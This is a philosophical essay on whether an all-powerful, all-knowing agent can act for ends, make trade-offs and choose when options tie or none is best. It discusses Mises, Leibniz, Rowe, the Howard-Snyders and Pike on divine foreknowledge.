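An all-powerful agent with this kind of mind would lack both means and alternatives to compare. If it couldn't think of a desert where there is actually a lake, it would have nothing to rank the lake above, so it could hardly have chosen the lake.

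But omnipotence doesn't require this kind of mind. An all-powerful agent gets whatever it *chooses*, not whatever it thinks of. An agent that couldn't picture a flood without causing one would have less control over the world than one that could. Kant used the idea of an intuitive understanding to show what is peculiar about ours, and claimed only that the idea involves no contradiction. On a milder reading of Kant, God represents each thing in full detail, including whether he wills it to exist. God then knows the lake as something he has willed, which doesn't imply that he couldn't have willed a desert.

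### Canals and chess moves

A canal leads to a lake by causing it, while the moves of a chess game lead to a win by being part of it. This difference determines which means an all-powerful agent can do without. The agent can choose an end without the means whenever that is logically possible, so it can have the lake without the canal. It cannot have the win without the moves, because that would be a contradiction, which no amount of power can bring about.

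An all-powerful agent that wants a lake doesn't need a canal, or the spades, pumps and money to build one, because a lake can exist without a canal. But if the agent wants to beat someone at chess by checkmate, it needs a game. It can put the pieces on the board with the other king trapped, and even make everyone remember a game, but it will not have won, because nobody played. To win, it and its opponent have to take turns making moves.

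These moves are means in the ordinary sense. A player gives up a bishop to open a line to the king, and opens the line to give checkmate. So an all-powerful chess player has ends and means, contrary to what Mises says. Mill's claim that an omnipotent being could have made any other means work equally well also fails here, because although the agent could change the rules so that losing a bishop wins the game, it would then be winning a different game.

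The philosopher Bernard Suits (1978), in *The Grasshopper*, makes this feature central to his account of games. According to *Homo Ludens*, Suits thinks that players try to achieve some state of affairs under rules that forbid more efficient ways of doing so, and that they accept those rules just because they make the activity possible. He sums up playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) quotes, he also distinguishes winning from the goal that players could describe without mentioning the game. In golf, that goal is getting a ball into a hole.

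An all-powerful agent could get a golf ball into the hole just by choosing for it to be there. But human golfers could also carry the ball to the hole and drop it in. They can play golf because they choose not to do this, and an all-powerful agent could likewise choose not to use its power.

It is harder to see how an all-powerful agent could have an end that requires effort. Some people value reaching a summit because the climb was hard for them, so an easy climb would not give them what they want. If nothing is hard for the agent, it can't have that kind of climb. A contingently all-powerful agent could give up its strength first, but then it would not be all-powerful during the climb.

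We might also doubt that ends like these are enough to live for. Suits imagined a Utopia whose inhabitants have everything they need and nothing left to do but play games. Deborah Vossen thinks he leaves them with a choice between mass delusion and oblivion (described in Research Outreach 2020). She tentatively proposes that the goal of life is to be fully absorbed in what one is doing, and that Utopians should devise magnificent games to achieve this. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers a similar question about people whose technology can do everything useful for them. If a pill could make them fit, they would have no reason to run for fitness, but they could still want to run a race on their own legs. These worries are about whether such a life would satisfy human beings, who may need to feel useful, so they don't show that an all-powerful agent couldn't play games.

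Many ends outside games also have parts that nobody can skip. An agent can't forgive someone who has done nothing wrong, or keep a promise that it never made. Another person's free consent is more complicated. Suppose the agent wants the people who live in the desert to agree freely to the lake. It can make them say "yes" and feel willing. But if nobody can cause another person's free decision, the agent has to ask them, and they might refuse.

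Some philosophers think a decision can be free even if something else caused it, as long as it came about in the right way, for instance through the person's own reasoning. If they are right, the agent can guarantee a free "yes" by arranging the causes. But it still has to let the people know what it is proposing, because nobody can consent to a proposal they don't know about.

### Ends that exclude each other

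Mises says that an almighty being never has to choose between unsatisfactory states or accept the lesser evil. Mill agrees: "Omnipotence does not need to weigh one consideration against another." Mill was answering people who say that God may have had a wise reason for leaving some good thing undone. He argues that the only such reason would be that God postponed it for the sake of something better. But an omnipotent being could have made the two goods compatible, so they are incompatible only if God willed it.

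Most of the trade-offs that people face exist because their power is limited. A surgeon has to cut a patient to remove a tumour, but an all-powerful agent could remove it without cutting. Such an agent could also provide both a school and a hospital to a town that can't afford both.

But some ends logically exclude each other. Suppose Ann and Bob are in a race, and each wants to be the only winner. An all-powerful agent cares about both of them, and values Ann's getting her wish at 6 and Bob's getting his at 5. Granting both wishes would be worth 11, but two people can't each be the only winner of the same race. Whether the agent lets one of them win, arranges a tie or cancels the race, at least one wish goes unmet. So if the agent regards an unmet wish as bad, it has to accept at least one bad thing, and it will choose Bob's disappointment as the lesser.

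Mill would say that the agent should make the two wishes compatible, but that would require the power to make contradictions true. So God did not will that the wishes be incompatible, unless Descartes was right that omnipotence includes this power.

A defender of Mises might reply that the agent could have changed what Bob wants, or never made anybody who likes winning. It could have, but it may care that people have their own wishes, and it may prefer a world with Ann and Bob to one without them. In that case, removing the conflict would also mean giving up something it values. It could also change its own ranking so that it no longer minded, but by its present ranking, it would then be giving up something that matters.

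Economists define the *cost* of a choice as the value of the best alternative given up. In this sense, even an almighty being has costs. How many it has depends on its goals. An agent that wanted only the lake would never face a trade-off, but one that cares about many people with wishes of their own will face them often.

### Could it do everything at one stroke?

Mises says that a being would act repeatedly only if it lacked the power to remove its uneasiness once and for all. Callahan, defending him for the Mises Institute, says that an omnipotent being could remove every future source of discontent with a single act, so it would have no need to keep intervening in history. If they are right, a god who intervenes more than once, for example by parting a sea and later sending bread from the sky, can't be omnipotent.

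An all-powerful agent could perhaps settle everything in one act, but it doesn't follow that it would. It would have a reason to do so if each act took effort or if waiting were unpleasant. But acting takes an all-powerful agent no effort, and waiting would be unpleasant only for an agent that was already uneasy. If the agent has a reason to act at all, and one act and a thousand acts would give it the same things, it may as well perform a thousand.

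Mises has a point that an all-powerful agent would not need to act more than once, even for ends that are spread over time. Suppose it wants a lake to be full every spring and dry every autumn. It could fill the lake each spring and drain it each autumn, or it could decree the whole cycle once, at the start. The end requires results at different times, but a single act can produce them all.

Other ends do require several acts, because the agent's own acts are part of them. An agent that wants to play a game of chess has to move more than once, and one that wants to talk with a friend every evening has to act again each evening.

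Many theologians would say that God performs a single eternal act with effects at many different times, so the question of repetition doesn't arise. Callahan allows for something similar, saying that God may have removed all his uneasiness in one action, which we can perceive only as repeated interventions. But if one act can look to us like many, the appearance of repeated action is not evidence that a being is less than almighty.

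Mill noticed that observation can't settle this. In *Theism*, which Jonathan Bennett has put into modern English (2005), Mill compares two ways God might govern nature. God might have given the world the power to run by itself and then left it alone, or he might will each event separately while keeping to general laws. Mill says science is equally consistent with both. He adds that many people have thought the second does God more credit, but that Leibniz objected that it likens God to a clockmaker whose clock stops unless he keeps it going by hand.

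Leibniz's complaint is close to Mises's, but whether repeated action is a sign of bad workmanship depends on what the maker wanted to make. The complaint is reasonable if the world is supposed to run without help, like a clock. If the world is supposed to be more like a violin, its need for continued action is not a flaw, just as a violin is no worse for going silent when the violinist stops.

### One plan and many choices

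The best reason for an all-powerful agent to act more than once seems to be that other people choose freely, so the agent may have to wait and see what they do. Even then, a single act could be enough if it included a response to each choice they might make.

Suppose that on Monday an all-powerful agent can ask the people of the desert whether they want a lake. They will freely say yes or no, and the agent doesn't know which, but thinks that each is equally likely. On Tuesday it either makes the lake or leaves the desert. The outcomes have these values for it:

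| On Monday | Answer | On Tuesday | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | Yes | Makes the lake | 10 |
| Asks | Yes | Leaves the desert | 2 |
| Asks | No | Makes the lake | 0 |
| Asks | No | Leaves the desert | 6 |
| Doesn't ask | None | Does whatever is best | 3 |

The agent could choose a complete plan on Monday, which means deciding in advance what to do after each possible answer. If it asks, it has four plans to choose from:

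- Make the lake whatever they answer: ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.
- Make the lake after a yes and leave the desert after a no: ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8.
- Leave the desert after a yes and make the lake after a no: ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1.
- Leave the desert whatever they answer: ½ × 2 + ½ × 6 = 4.

The best plan is to ask the people what they want and then do it. This plan is worth 8, while not asking is worth 3. If the agent had to choose the lake or the desert unconditionally, it could get at most 5.

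Alternatively, the agent could decide as it goes. On Tuesday, if the answer was yes, it compares 10 with 2 and makes the lake. If it was no, it compares 0 with 6 and leaves the desert. On Monday it can predict these choices, so it values asking at ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8, and asks. It therefore acts exactly as it would under the best plan.

This is no accident of the numbers. Write *V*(yes, *a*) for the value of doing *a* after a yes, and *V*(no, *b*) for the value of doing *b* after a no. Then:

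max over *a* and *b* of [½ *V*(yes, *a*) + ½ *V*(no, *b*)] = ½ max *V*(yes, *a*) + ½ max *V*(no, *b*)

The left side is the value of the best plan, and the right side is the value of making the best choice after each answer. They are equal because what the agent does after a yes doesn't affect what it gets after a no. So an agent can achieve as much by one act, choosing a plan, as by many separate choices, as Mises supposed. But the equation also means that an agent that makes many choices can do just as well as one that acts once, so making many choices doesn't show that an agent lacks power.

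The two ways of acting can lead to different results, for example when the agent gets an answer it did not foresee. The people might say, "Yes, but leave the north shore dry," which a plan for a plain yes or no doesn't cover. An agent that decides as it goes can think about this answer on Tuesday. An all-knowing agent would have listed every possible answer beforehand, so it wouldn't have this problem.

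The agent's ranking might also change. Suppose that on Tuesday it cares less about consent and values a lake that the people refused at 7. If it decides as it goes, it will make the lake even if the people refuse, since 7 is more than 6. By Monday's values, this policy is worth only 5, while the plan was worth 8. So on Monday the agent would want to commit itself in advance to the plan, which a perfect agent with a stable ranking would have no reason to do.

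How the agent came to act might also matter. A machine with a recorded reply to everything a caller might say could give the same answers as a person who was listening. If the agent wants to listen to people, and not only to respond correctly, a plan that fixes its replies in advance may leave out something it values. But a plan that took every possible answer seriously might already be a kind of listening, so it isn't clear how much this case shows.

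Sometimes people react to the agent's plan itself. Suppose the lake's dam is cracked. The villagers can mend it on Monday, and if they don't, the agent can mend it on Tuesday. The agent would like the villagers to look after their own dam, so it assigns a value of 10 to their mending it, 4 to mending it itself, and 0 to the dam staying broken. The villagers would rather not do the work, and will mend the dam only if they expect that the agent won't.

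If the agent decides as it goes, it will mend the dam on Tuesday, because that gets it 4 rather than 0. The villagers know this, so they do nothing, and the agent ends up with 4. If it could commit on Monday to leaving the dam broken, and the villagers believed it, they would mend the dam and the agent would get 10. The equation fails because what the agent would do about a broken dam affects whether the dam is broken.

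An all-powerful agent has particular trouble with such plans, since it will still be able to mend the dam on Tuesday. In the same passage as his one-stroke argument, Mises asks whether an almighty being could make something that it couldn't interfere with later, and says that either answer means it isn't almighty. A contingently all-powerful agent could give up its power over the dam. An essentially all-powerful one can't, but it can promise the villagers that it will leave the dam alone. Suppose breaking that promise would lower its payoff by 5. Mending the dam on Tuesday is then worth 4 − 5 = −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets from leaving the dam broken. If the villagers know how much the agent minds breaking its promise, they will mend the dam themselves, and the agent will get its 10 even though it decides as it goes.

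## Can a perfect agent choose when one option is best, or when none is?

The comparison of plans with separate choices assumed that there was a best plan. This is usually a safe assumption for a limited agent, because its limits rule out most of what it might otherwise want. Villagers with spades and one dry summer can dig a lake at most three metres deep, so if deeper lakes are better, that depth is their best option. An all-powerful agent can have a lake of any depth, so only its own ranking can make one depth the best.

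What an agent knows also affects which choices are reasonable. Villagers may reasonably choose the worse of two valleys if they can't tell which will hold water, but an all-knowing agent could never justify a worse choice by ignorance.

The perfect agent in this section is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly rational. A perfectly rational agent never chooses one option while ranking another available option higher. Neither power nor knowledge guarantees such rationality, but most writers on the problem assume it, and usually assume the agent is perfectly good as well.

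### One best option

Suppose the agent prefers a lake ten metres deep to everything else it could bring about. It knows this and nothing can stop it, so it is certain to make that lake. But if the agent could not have done anything else, it is not obvious that it chose to make the lake.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held that God surveys every possible world, meaning every complete way that things could be, and creates the best one. In a passage of the *Theodicy* quoted in Rowe's *Can God be Free?* (2002), he says that anyone who does less good than they could must lack either wisdom or goodness. Leibniz thought that God still has a choice, because other worlds are possible in themselves, meaning that their descriptions contain no contradiction. A world with a desert in place of the lake is possible in this sense, although God is certain not to create it. Unlike Spinoza's God, who acts without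 comparing anything, Leibniz's God rejects that world because it compares badly with the best one, and rejecting something for a reason is a way of choosing.

Rowe objects that Leibniz's God is not free. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. Necessarily, God exists and is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good.
2. Necessarily, such a being creates the best world it can.
3. Necessarily, this world is the best.
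4. So, necessarily, God creates this world.

Whatever follows from necessary truths is itself necessary. The desert world may contain no contradiction in itself, but God's creating it would contradict God's nature. Leibniz said that God's choice of the best is certain but not absolutely necessary. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Rowe's later book, *Can God Be Free?*, Rowe agrees with many earlier commentators that Leibniz failed to reconcile this with God's essential goodness. Rowe adds that we would have no reason to thank God for the world, since God had to create it.

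Robert Adams argues that God need not create the best world. He imagines a lesser world whose inhabitants are all at least as happy as they would be in any other world, and would not exist at all in the best one. God would wrong none of them by creating it. Adams compares God to a man who breeds goldfish instead of dogs, and who does nothing wrong even if dogs are more excellent animals. Rowe replies that this shows only that God has no *duty* to create the best world. People sometimes do more good than duty requires, and Rowe argues that a perfectly good being would do so whenever it could.

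The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom* discusses a further consequence, called modal collapse. If God exists in every possible world and can create only the best, then only one world is possible, and there are no other possible worlds for it to be better than. Leibniz could reply that God can still compare descriptions of different worlds, even if only one of those worlds could exist. Similarly, a chess master can compare the winning move with a blunder and see what is wrong with the blunder, even if she is incapable of playing it.

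Rowe may well be right about freedom, if being free requires that one could have done otherwise. But acting doesn't require that ability. A woman who sees a toddler about to drink bleach may be unable to do anything but grab the bottle, given what she cares about, and she still acts with a goal. Deserving gratitude may not require the ability to do otherwise either. In an example from Thomas Senor, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an aunt sends generous presents because her upbringing and religious convictions leave her unable to resist. Senor thinks her nephews and nieces should thank her anyway.

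### Equal options

Now suppose that two possible lakes, one in the eastern valley and one in the western valley, tie for best in the agent's view. Philosophers illustrate this problem with Buridan's ass, a donkey that stands midway between two equal bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either.

Leibniz accepted that the donkey would starve if the case could arise, but he denied that it could. His principle of sufficient reason holds that nothing happens without a reason why it happens instead of something else. If God faced two equally good worlds, with none better, he would have no reason to create one instead of the other, so he would create neither. Since a world exists, Leibniz inferred that one possible world must be better than all the others.

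Samuel Clarke, an English clergyman and friend of Isaac Newton, argued with Leibniz in letters from 1715 and 1716 about whether God can choose between equally good options. Clarke agreed with Newton that space exists independently of the things in it and is the same everywhere, so he thought God could have put the whole material universe somewhere else without making it any better or worse. Clarke held that God simply willed one place, and that his will was reason enough. Leibniz replied that a will without a motive is a fiction. He concluded that there is no space apart from the relations between things, so the universe would not be in a different place if God had "moved" it. He also denied that any two things are exactly alike, and told Clarke about a gentleman who had searched a garden for two identical leaves and found none.

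Clarke complained that Leibniz treated the mind like a pair of scales, which don't move when the weights are equal because they have no power to move themselves. An agent has that power, Clarke argued, and may have a very good reason to act even when two ways of acting are equally good.

Clarke seems right on this point. Suppose each lake is worth 10 and the desert is worth 3. The agent has no reason to prefer the eastern lake to the western one, but it has a good reason to make *one* of them, since either is better than the desert. If it did nothing because it couldn't break the tie, it would end up with the desert, the option it ranks lowest, which would be a strange result of perfect rationality. A shopper in front of two identical tins of soup just takes one. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this "picking", and kept the word "choosing" for cases where a preference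 determines which option is taken.

Leibniz can still object, correctly, that nothing explains why the agent made the eastern lake and not the western one, and anyone who accepts his principle will find this intolerable. But we can explain why the agent made a lake at all, and that is enough for it to have acted for an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that God is in one respect worse placed than the donkey. The donkey can leave both bales alone, but a God who creates nothing has still settled that the actual world contains nothing besides God.

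Edward Wierenga objects that if God is free only in such cases, he is free only when it doesn't matter what he does. This is a fair complaint about freedom, but the agent's decision to have a lake at all matters a good deal.

An agent can have no best option even when the options are not equally good. William Mann imagines Teresa, who must choose between serving the dying poor in Calcutta and a successful career in opera. Neither life seems better than the other. But they don't seem exactly equal either, because then one more outstanding performance of *Tosca* would make the opera career the better choice, which is absurd. Complete knowledge would not help Teresa if the two lives have no common scale. She might reasonably follow her inclination, and Brian Leftow suggests that God could do the same. He argues that acting on a preference one has no reason for is still more rational than ignoring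 it and choosing arbitrarily.

### No best option

Suppose instead that the agent can choose any one option from an endless series numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that option *n* is worth *n* to it. Whichever option it chooses, the next is worth 1 more. So an agent that never chooses an option when it could have a better one can't choose any of them.

It may seem that the problem comes from allowing unlimited value. But suppose that option *n* is worth 1 − 1/*n*, so that no option is worth as much as 1:

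| Option | Value if option *n* is worth *n* | Value if option *n* is worth 1 − 1/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.999999 |

There is still no best option, because the next one is always slightly better:

(1 − 1/(*n* + 1)) − (1 − 1/*n*) = 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)) > 0

The bound does make the loss less serious. An agent that chooses option 1,000 gives up less than 0.001 compared with any alternative. When values have no bound, the same agent has passed over options that are better by arbitrarily large amounts.

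If an agent has finitely many options and can rank any two of them consistently, at least one must be best. The agent can find a best option by going down the list, always keeping the better of the option it has and the next one.

An infinite set of options may or may not have a best one. Suppose the options are points in ordinary *n*-dimensional space, such as lakes that differ in length, width and depth. A best option exists if the set is closed and bounded and value varies continuously, meaning without jumps. The set is bounded if none of the quantities can grow without limit. It is closed if it includes every point that options in the set come arbitrarily close to.

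We can see why each condition matters by considering only the lake's depth:

- If deeper is better and any depth from 0 to 10 metres is available, including 10, then the best lake is 10 metres deep.
- If the depth must be *less* than 10 metres, the set is not closed, and there is no best lake. A lake of 9.9 metres is worse than one of 9.99.
- If any depth at all is available, the set is not bounded, and again there is no best lake.
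- If depths up to and including 10 metres are available, but at exactly 10 the lake bursts its banks and becomes worthless, then value jumps and no lake is best.

So it helped the villagers that their time and spades were limited, because this made their set of options closed and bounded, and therefore gave them a best option to choose.

These conditions guarantee a best option, but there can be one without them. If an agent prefers lakes 5 metres deep and likes a lake less the further it is from that depth, 5 metres is best even if the agent could make an ocean. Some goals can also be fully achieved. A chess player who wants only to win can't do better than checkmate. Unlimited power creates the problem only for an agent whose ranking has no top among the things it can bring about.

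### The wine that always improves

The philosopher John Pollock gave an everyday version of the problem in 1983, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. Ordinary fine wine improves for some years and then goes bad, but Pollock imagines an EverBetter Wine that keeps improving forever and asks when we should drink it.

Suppose a wine gets better every day. A mortal who knows when she will die should drink it on the last day she can. Someone who lives forever has no last day, so if she waits whenever the wine will be better tomorrow, she will never drink it, which is worse than drinking it on any day.

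Foreseeing her own decisions doesn't help her much. Suppose she plans to drink the wine on day 1,000. If she expects that she would still drink it later, waiting is better. If she expects that she would never drink it after letting day 1,000 pass, she should drink it that day. But on day 1,001, drinking would again be better than never drinking, so she has no good reason to expect that she would abstain forever.

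The wine drinker may put off drinking forever, but she could avoid this by binding herself to a date. The perfect agent had no need to commit itself when planning for two possible answers from the people of the desert, though its ranking was just as stable as hers. She still has to choose the date, and a later one would always be better.

An all-powerful agent needn't wait, since it could produce a bottle with a thousand years' ageing at once, but it would then have to decide how many years to give it. Pollock himself came to doubt that rational choice aims at an optimum. In *Plans And Decisions*, Pollock (2005) describes decision-making as an endless process with no precise target, rather than a search that stops at the best plan. This suits people, who keep thinking of better plans, but an all-knowing agent already knows every plan and will never think of a new one.

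### Rowe's argument and the randomising creator

Many theologians and philosophers, including Aquinas, have thought that for every world God could create there is a better one. Rowe argues that if they are right, no perfect being created a world. He relies on the principle that if an all-knowing being creates a world when it could have created a better one, there could be a morally better being. But nobody could be morally better than God. So either God does not exist, or the actual world is the best that an all-powerful being could create, which Rowe notes few people are ready to say.

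Rowe agrees that God can't be at fault for failing to create the best world if there is no best world. His complaint is that, whichever world God creates, he could have created a better one. He asks us to imagine a creator who looks over an endless series of ever better worlds and settles on the first and least good of them, where some lower animal has one moment of pleasure and nothing else of value happens. This creator could not defend the choice well by saying that there was no best world.

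In *How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World*, Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder (1994) describe a creator called Jove, who is all-powerful, all-knowing and good. Jove first sets aside the worlds he finds unacceptable, for example those in which some lives are not worth living. He numbers the others from the least good upwards. Then he builds a device that selects a number at random when he presses a button. He presses it and gets world 777.

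A creator who made nothing would not be morally better than Jove, since a world of happy creatures is better than none. Juno, who uses the same kind of device and gets world 999, is not morally better than Jove either, only luckier. Thor uses no device and picks world 888 because it is better than world 777. But if his principle is never to create a world when there is a better one, it rules out every world, including 888, and he will create nothing.

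Under the standard rules of probability, the device can't give every world the same chance. If that chance were above zero, the chances of enough worlds would add up to more than 1, and if it were zero, the chances of all the worlds would add up to 0. So the device must make some worlds more likely than others. It could, for instance, toss a coin until it lands heads and create the world whose number is the number of tosses. But then Jove could have built a device that does the same and adds 1,000 to the result, which would give him a better world however many tosses it took. So he has no best device to choose, just as he had no best world.

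The Howard-Snyders don't need the device, and they drop it at the end of their article. They allow that Jove might have to pick a device arbitrarily to avoid creating nothing, and say that he could just as well have picked world 777 itself arbitrarily.

Rowe replied that Thor has higher standards, since Jove would have accepted world 1 if the device had selected it, while Thor accepts nothing below world 888. In *The Real Problem of No Best World* (Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder, 1996), the Howard-Snyders ask why Thor sets his minimum there. If his reason is that the worlds above the minimum are better than those below it, the same reason tells him to keep raising it forever. If he has no reason, his choice is as arbitrary as Jove's. Rowe would need an endless series of ever higher standards, each of which a creator could reasonably stop at, and the Howard-Snyders see no reason to believe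 that such a series exists.

In the 2002 article, Rowe replies that Jove and Thor act on the same two principles. Each refuses to create a world that isn't good, or a good world that he judges unacceptable given that he could create a better one. Thor just judges more worlds unacceptable. He rejects worlds 1 to 800, then picks at random from the rest and gets 888. Rowe doesn't think this requires an endless series of principles, but he adds that such a series might be odd without being impossible. He suggests that if there can be endlessly many better worlds, there could also be endlessly many better creators.

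Kraay (2005) judged that none of the published replies to Rowe was decisive, but that Rowe needed to defend his argument further. Rowe's description makes Thor sound better than Jove, but the only reason to prefer a line at 800 to a line at 1 is that it is higher, and a line at 900 is higher still. If higher standards always make a better creator, there can't be a best creator, for the same reason that there can't be a largest number.

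Peter van Inwagen thinks this is the wrong way to judge an agent. In *Improvable Creations* (van Inwagen, 2024), he imagines that the Devil offers to let Susan, a perfect mother, choose the probability that her son comes to a bad end. She may choose any probability above zero, so whatever she chooses, she could have chosen a smaller one. (The value of her options is bounded, since none could be better than making her son perfectly safe.) Van Inwagen denies that the offer makes her a worse mother, because whether she is perfect depends on what she is like, not on whether her options include a best one.

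He is surely right that a mother doesn't get worse because the Devil has visited her. Rowe could answer that her choice reveals what she was already like. It might, if she named one half. But if she names one in a trillion, it is hard to believe that a mother who named one in two trillion would love her son more.

Either way, Rowe's conclusion is about moral perfection. He doesn't deny that Jove, Juno and Thor can each create a world. If he is right, an all-powerful and all-knowing agent in their position can act but can't be morally unsurpassable.

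### Is "good enough" good enough?

Susan stops somewhere, and the immortal drinker must too if she is ever to taste the wine. Choosing an option that is good enough, even though better ones are available, is called satisficing. Economists usually recommend it to people because looking for something better takes time and effort. Someone selling a house, for example, might accept the first decent offer instead of waiting another year.

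A perfect agent can't justify stopping in this way, because it doesn't have to search and gives up nothing by taking a better option. If one option is best, the agent seems to have no reason to settle for less. Adams's breeder may prefer goldfish because he likes them or has only a small house, but then goldfish are not clearly the worse choice for *him*.

When no option is best, a correct theory of rationality should require such an agent to satisfice, or choose an option that is good enough, argues Bruce Langtry, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. A theory that required it to reject every option with a better alternative would leave it with nothing, which is worse than any of the options. For Langtry, a good enough world should be far better than worlds that only just avoid being disappointing by the values used to rank them. For a lake, this might mean enough water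 for everyone who lives nearby to drink, fish and sail, with plenty to spare.

A critic can ask why the agent should stop there. If option *n* is worth *n*, moving from 1,000 to 1,001 adds as much value as moving from 1 to 2, and is just as easy. In this respect the agent is in a worse position than one choosing between two equal lakes, which has no reason to avoid the eastern one. An agent that picks option 1,000 always has a reason to reject it, because option 1,001 is better. Satisficing can't remove that objection, and neither can raising the threshold.

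But the same objection applies to every option, so it can't be a reason to choose nothing. Whether the agent is irrational depends on what we require of it. If a rational agent must never choose an option when it could have a better one, nobody can choose rationally from an endless series of better options. If a choice is irrational only when the agent could have avoided that kind of fault, choosing option 1,000 is not irrational. The second standard seems fairer, but the agent can act whichever standard we use.

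The ranking model needs a small correction. If an agent acts for an end only when the option it chooses ranks above *all* the alternatives, it can't act for an end when options tie or when none is best. But an agent can have a reason to choose an option because that option ranks above *some* alternative, such as leaving things as they are. Jove's reason for creating world 777 is that it is much better than nothing, though this doesn't explain why he didn't create world 778.

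The problem, then, is aiming for the maximum. If every lake could be deeper, even an omnipotent agent can't make the deepest possible lake, because there can't be one. But if its goal is a lake deep enough to sail on, it can have one at once, even if it would prefer a deeper one.

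## Can one agent be both all-knowing and all-powerful?

The agent that had to settle on one lake was both all-powerful and all-knowing, but Mises denied that any agent could be both. He argues in *Human Action* (Mises Institute text) that omniscience presupposes a future that is already "unalterably determined". An all-knowing agent could not change anything in that future, so its power would be limited.

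Suppose the agent knows on Monday that there will be a lake in the desert on Tuesday. If Mises is right, the lake is now coming whether the agent likes it or not. (The perfect agent here is all-powerful and all-knowing, and its knowledge includes foreknowledge.)

### From "it will happen" to "it has to happen"

Mises's reasoning seems to be this:

1. If the agent knows that there will be a lake, then necessarily there will be a lake.
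2. If necessarily there will be a lake, nobody can prevent it, however powerful they are.
3. So if the agent knows that there will be a lake, it can't prevent it.

Step 1 is ambiguous, as Aquinas noticed in a similar argument about human freedom, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. It could mean that the whole conditional is necessary:

Necessarily, if the agent knows that there will be a lake, there will be a lake.

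This is true, because nobody can know something false. But step 1 could also mean that the lake itself is necessary:

If the agent knows that there will be a lake, then there had to be a lake.

The conclusion follows only if step 1 has this meaning, but with this meaning step 1 is false. An all-knowing agent knows every truth, including truths about things that could have been otherwise. Similarly, a widow has necessarily been married, but it doesn't follow that she had to marry.

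People make much the same mistake without mentioning knowledge. Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, recalls an argument popular in London during the bombing. The siren sounds, and a man sets off for the air-raid shelter. A fatalist tells him that either he is going to be killed by a bomb or he isn't. If he is, his precautions won't work. If he isn't, he doesn't need them. So he may as well stay at home.

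Dummett assumes that nobody wants to accept this, and looks for the flaw in the word "if" rather than in "necessarily". Suppose the man goes to the shelter and survives, while a bomb flattens his house. The fatalist infers from "he will survive" that he will survive *if he stays at home*. Logicians use "if" in a weak sense that allows this inference. In that sense, a conditional is true whenever its "if" clause is false. Since the man doesn't stay at home, "if he stays at home, he will be killed" is also true. So the fatalist's conditional is compatible with the shelter having saved him, and it gives the man no reason to stay at home.

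In everyday speech, "he will survive if he stays at home" usually means that he *would* survive if he stayed there, which doesn't follow from the fact that he will survive. Likewise, even if there will be a lake on Tuesday, it doesn't follow that there would be one if the agent did nothing, because there may be a lake only because the agent will make it.

Mises also relies on the word "change". Garrett, in *Fatalism*, points out that changing the past is logically impossible, because some event would then both have occurred and not have occurred. Changing the future in this sense is also impossible. If there will be a lake on Tuesday, nobody can make it true both that there will be one and that there won't. But people don't need to change the future in this sense to affect it. Dummett gives the example of a father who prays, before his son's ship sails, for a safe crossing. The father is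 asking God to see to it, when the time comes, that his son doesn't drown, not to make what is going to happen not happen.

Knowing what will happen doesn't reduce an agent's power. Even an agent that knew nothing about the future couldn't make something that will happen not happen, because that is a contradiction.

### Can the agent make its own knowledge false?

One limit does survive. If the agent knows that there will be a lake, it can't also bring it about that there is no lake. Nelson Pike turned this into a more difficult argument in 1965, using the idea that the past is fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives a version about a man called Jones mowing his lawn, which we can adapt to the lake. Suppose the agent is infallible:

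1. Eighty years ago, the agent believed that there would be a lake on Tuesday.
2. That belief is now part of the past, and nobody can do anything about the past.
3. Since the agent is infallible, its having had that belief guarantees the lake.
4. If nobody can do anything about one fact, and that fact guarantees another, then nobody can do anything about the other fact either.
5. So nobody can do anything about the lake, including the agent.

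Pike worried about human freedom. An agent might be all-powerful even if humans were not free, but it could hardly be all-powerful if its own earlier beliefs determined what it did. The encyclopedia mentions Swinburne's suggestion that God's foreknowledge might conflict with some of God's own free actions in the same way.

Boethius would reject step 1, because a God outside time doesn't hold beliefs at particular times. But it was presumably *true* eighty years ago that God timelessly knows about the lake, and Plantinga and others have pointed out that the argument can start from there instead. Rice, in *Divine omniscience, timelessness, and the power to do otherwise*, also thinks the argument gives no good reason to put God outside time.

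Plantinga himself prefers to deny that Jones is stuck. Jones can spend the day indoors, and if he did, God would never have believed that he would mow the lawn. For the agent and its lake, there are two consistent histories:

| What the agent knew beforehand | What it chooses | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| There will be a lake | To make the lake | There is a lake |
| There will be a desert | To leave the desert | There is a desert |

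The agent can have a choice between a lake and a desert even though there is no possible history in which it knew there would be a lake and then left the desert as it was. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), a paper on game theory, adopts this weaker idea of free choice, in which a player could have acted otherwise even though someone correctly predicted the choice.

Some philosophers don't accept that anyone has even this much power over past beliefs, and according to the encyclopedia, none of the replies to Pike is entirely convincing. But the direction of the dependence matters a good deal. If the agent makes the lake *because* it once believed that it would, its old belief controls it, but if it had the belief because it was going to make the lake, the belief constrains it no more than an accurate diary would.

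Suppose a seer with perfect foresight but ordinary strength foresees a flood that will destroy her village whatever she does. She is powerless to stop it, but she would be just as powerless if she hadn't foreseen it. An all-powerful agent is never in her position, because it could stop any flood it chose to stop. If it foresees a flood, it foresees one that it will cause or allow.

Dummett draws a related distinction between predicting an event from causal laws and knowing about it because one intends to bring it about. If a doctor predicts from the course of a disease that a patient won't recover, she can't consistently believe that she is able to cure him. But a woman who knows that she won't miss her train, because she means to leave early, can still believe that she is able to miss it. Dummett mentions a school of Dominican theologians who compared God's foreknowledge to knowledge of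 this second sort. He dislikes their view because it implies that God directly brings about everything that happens. An agent that foresees what it will *allow*, as well as what it will do, seems to avoid this. (Whether it can still form an intention to do what it already knows it will do is a separate problem.)

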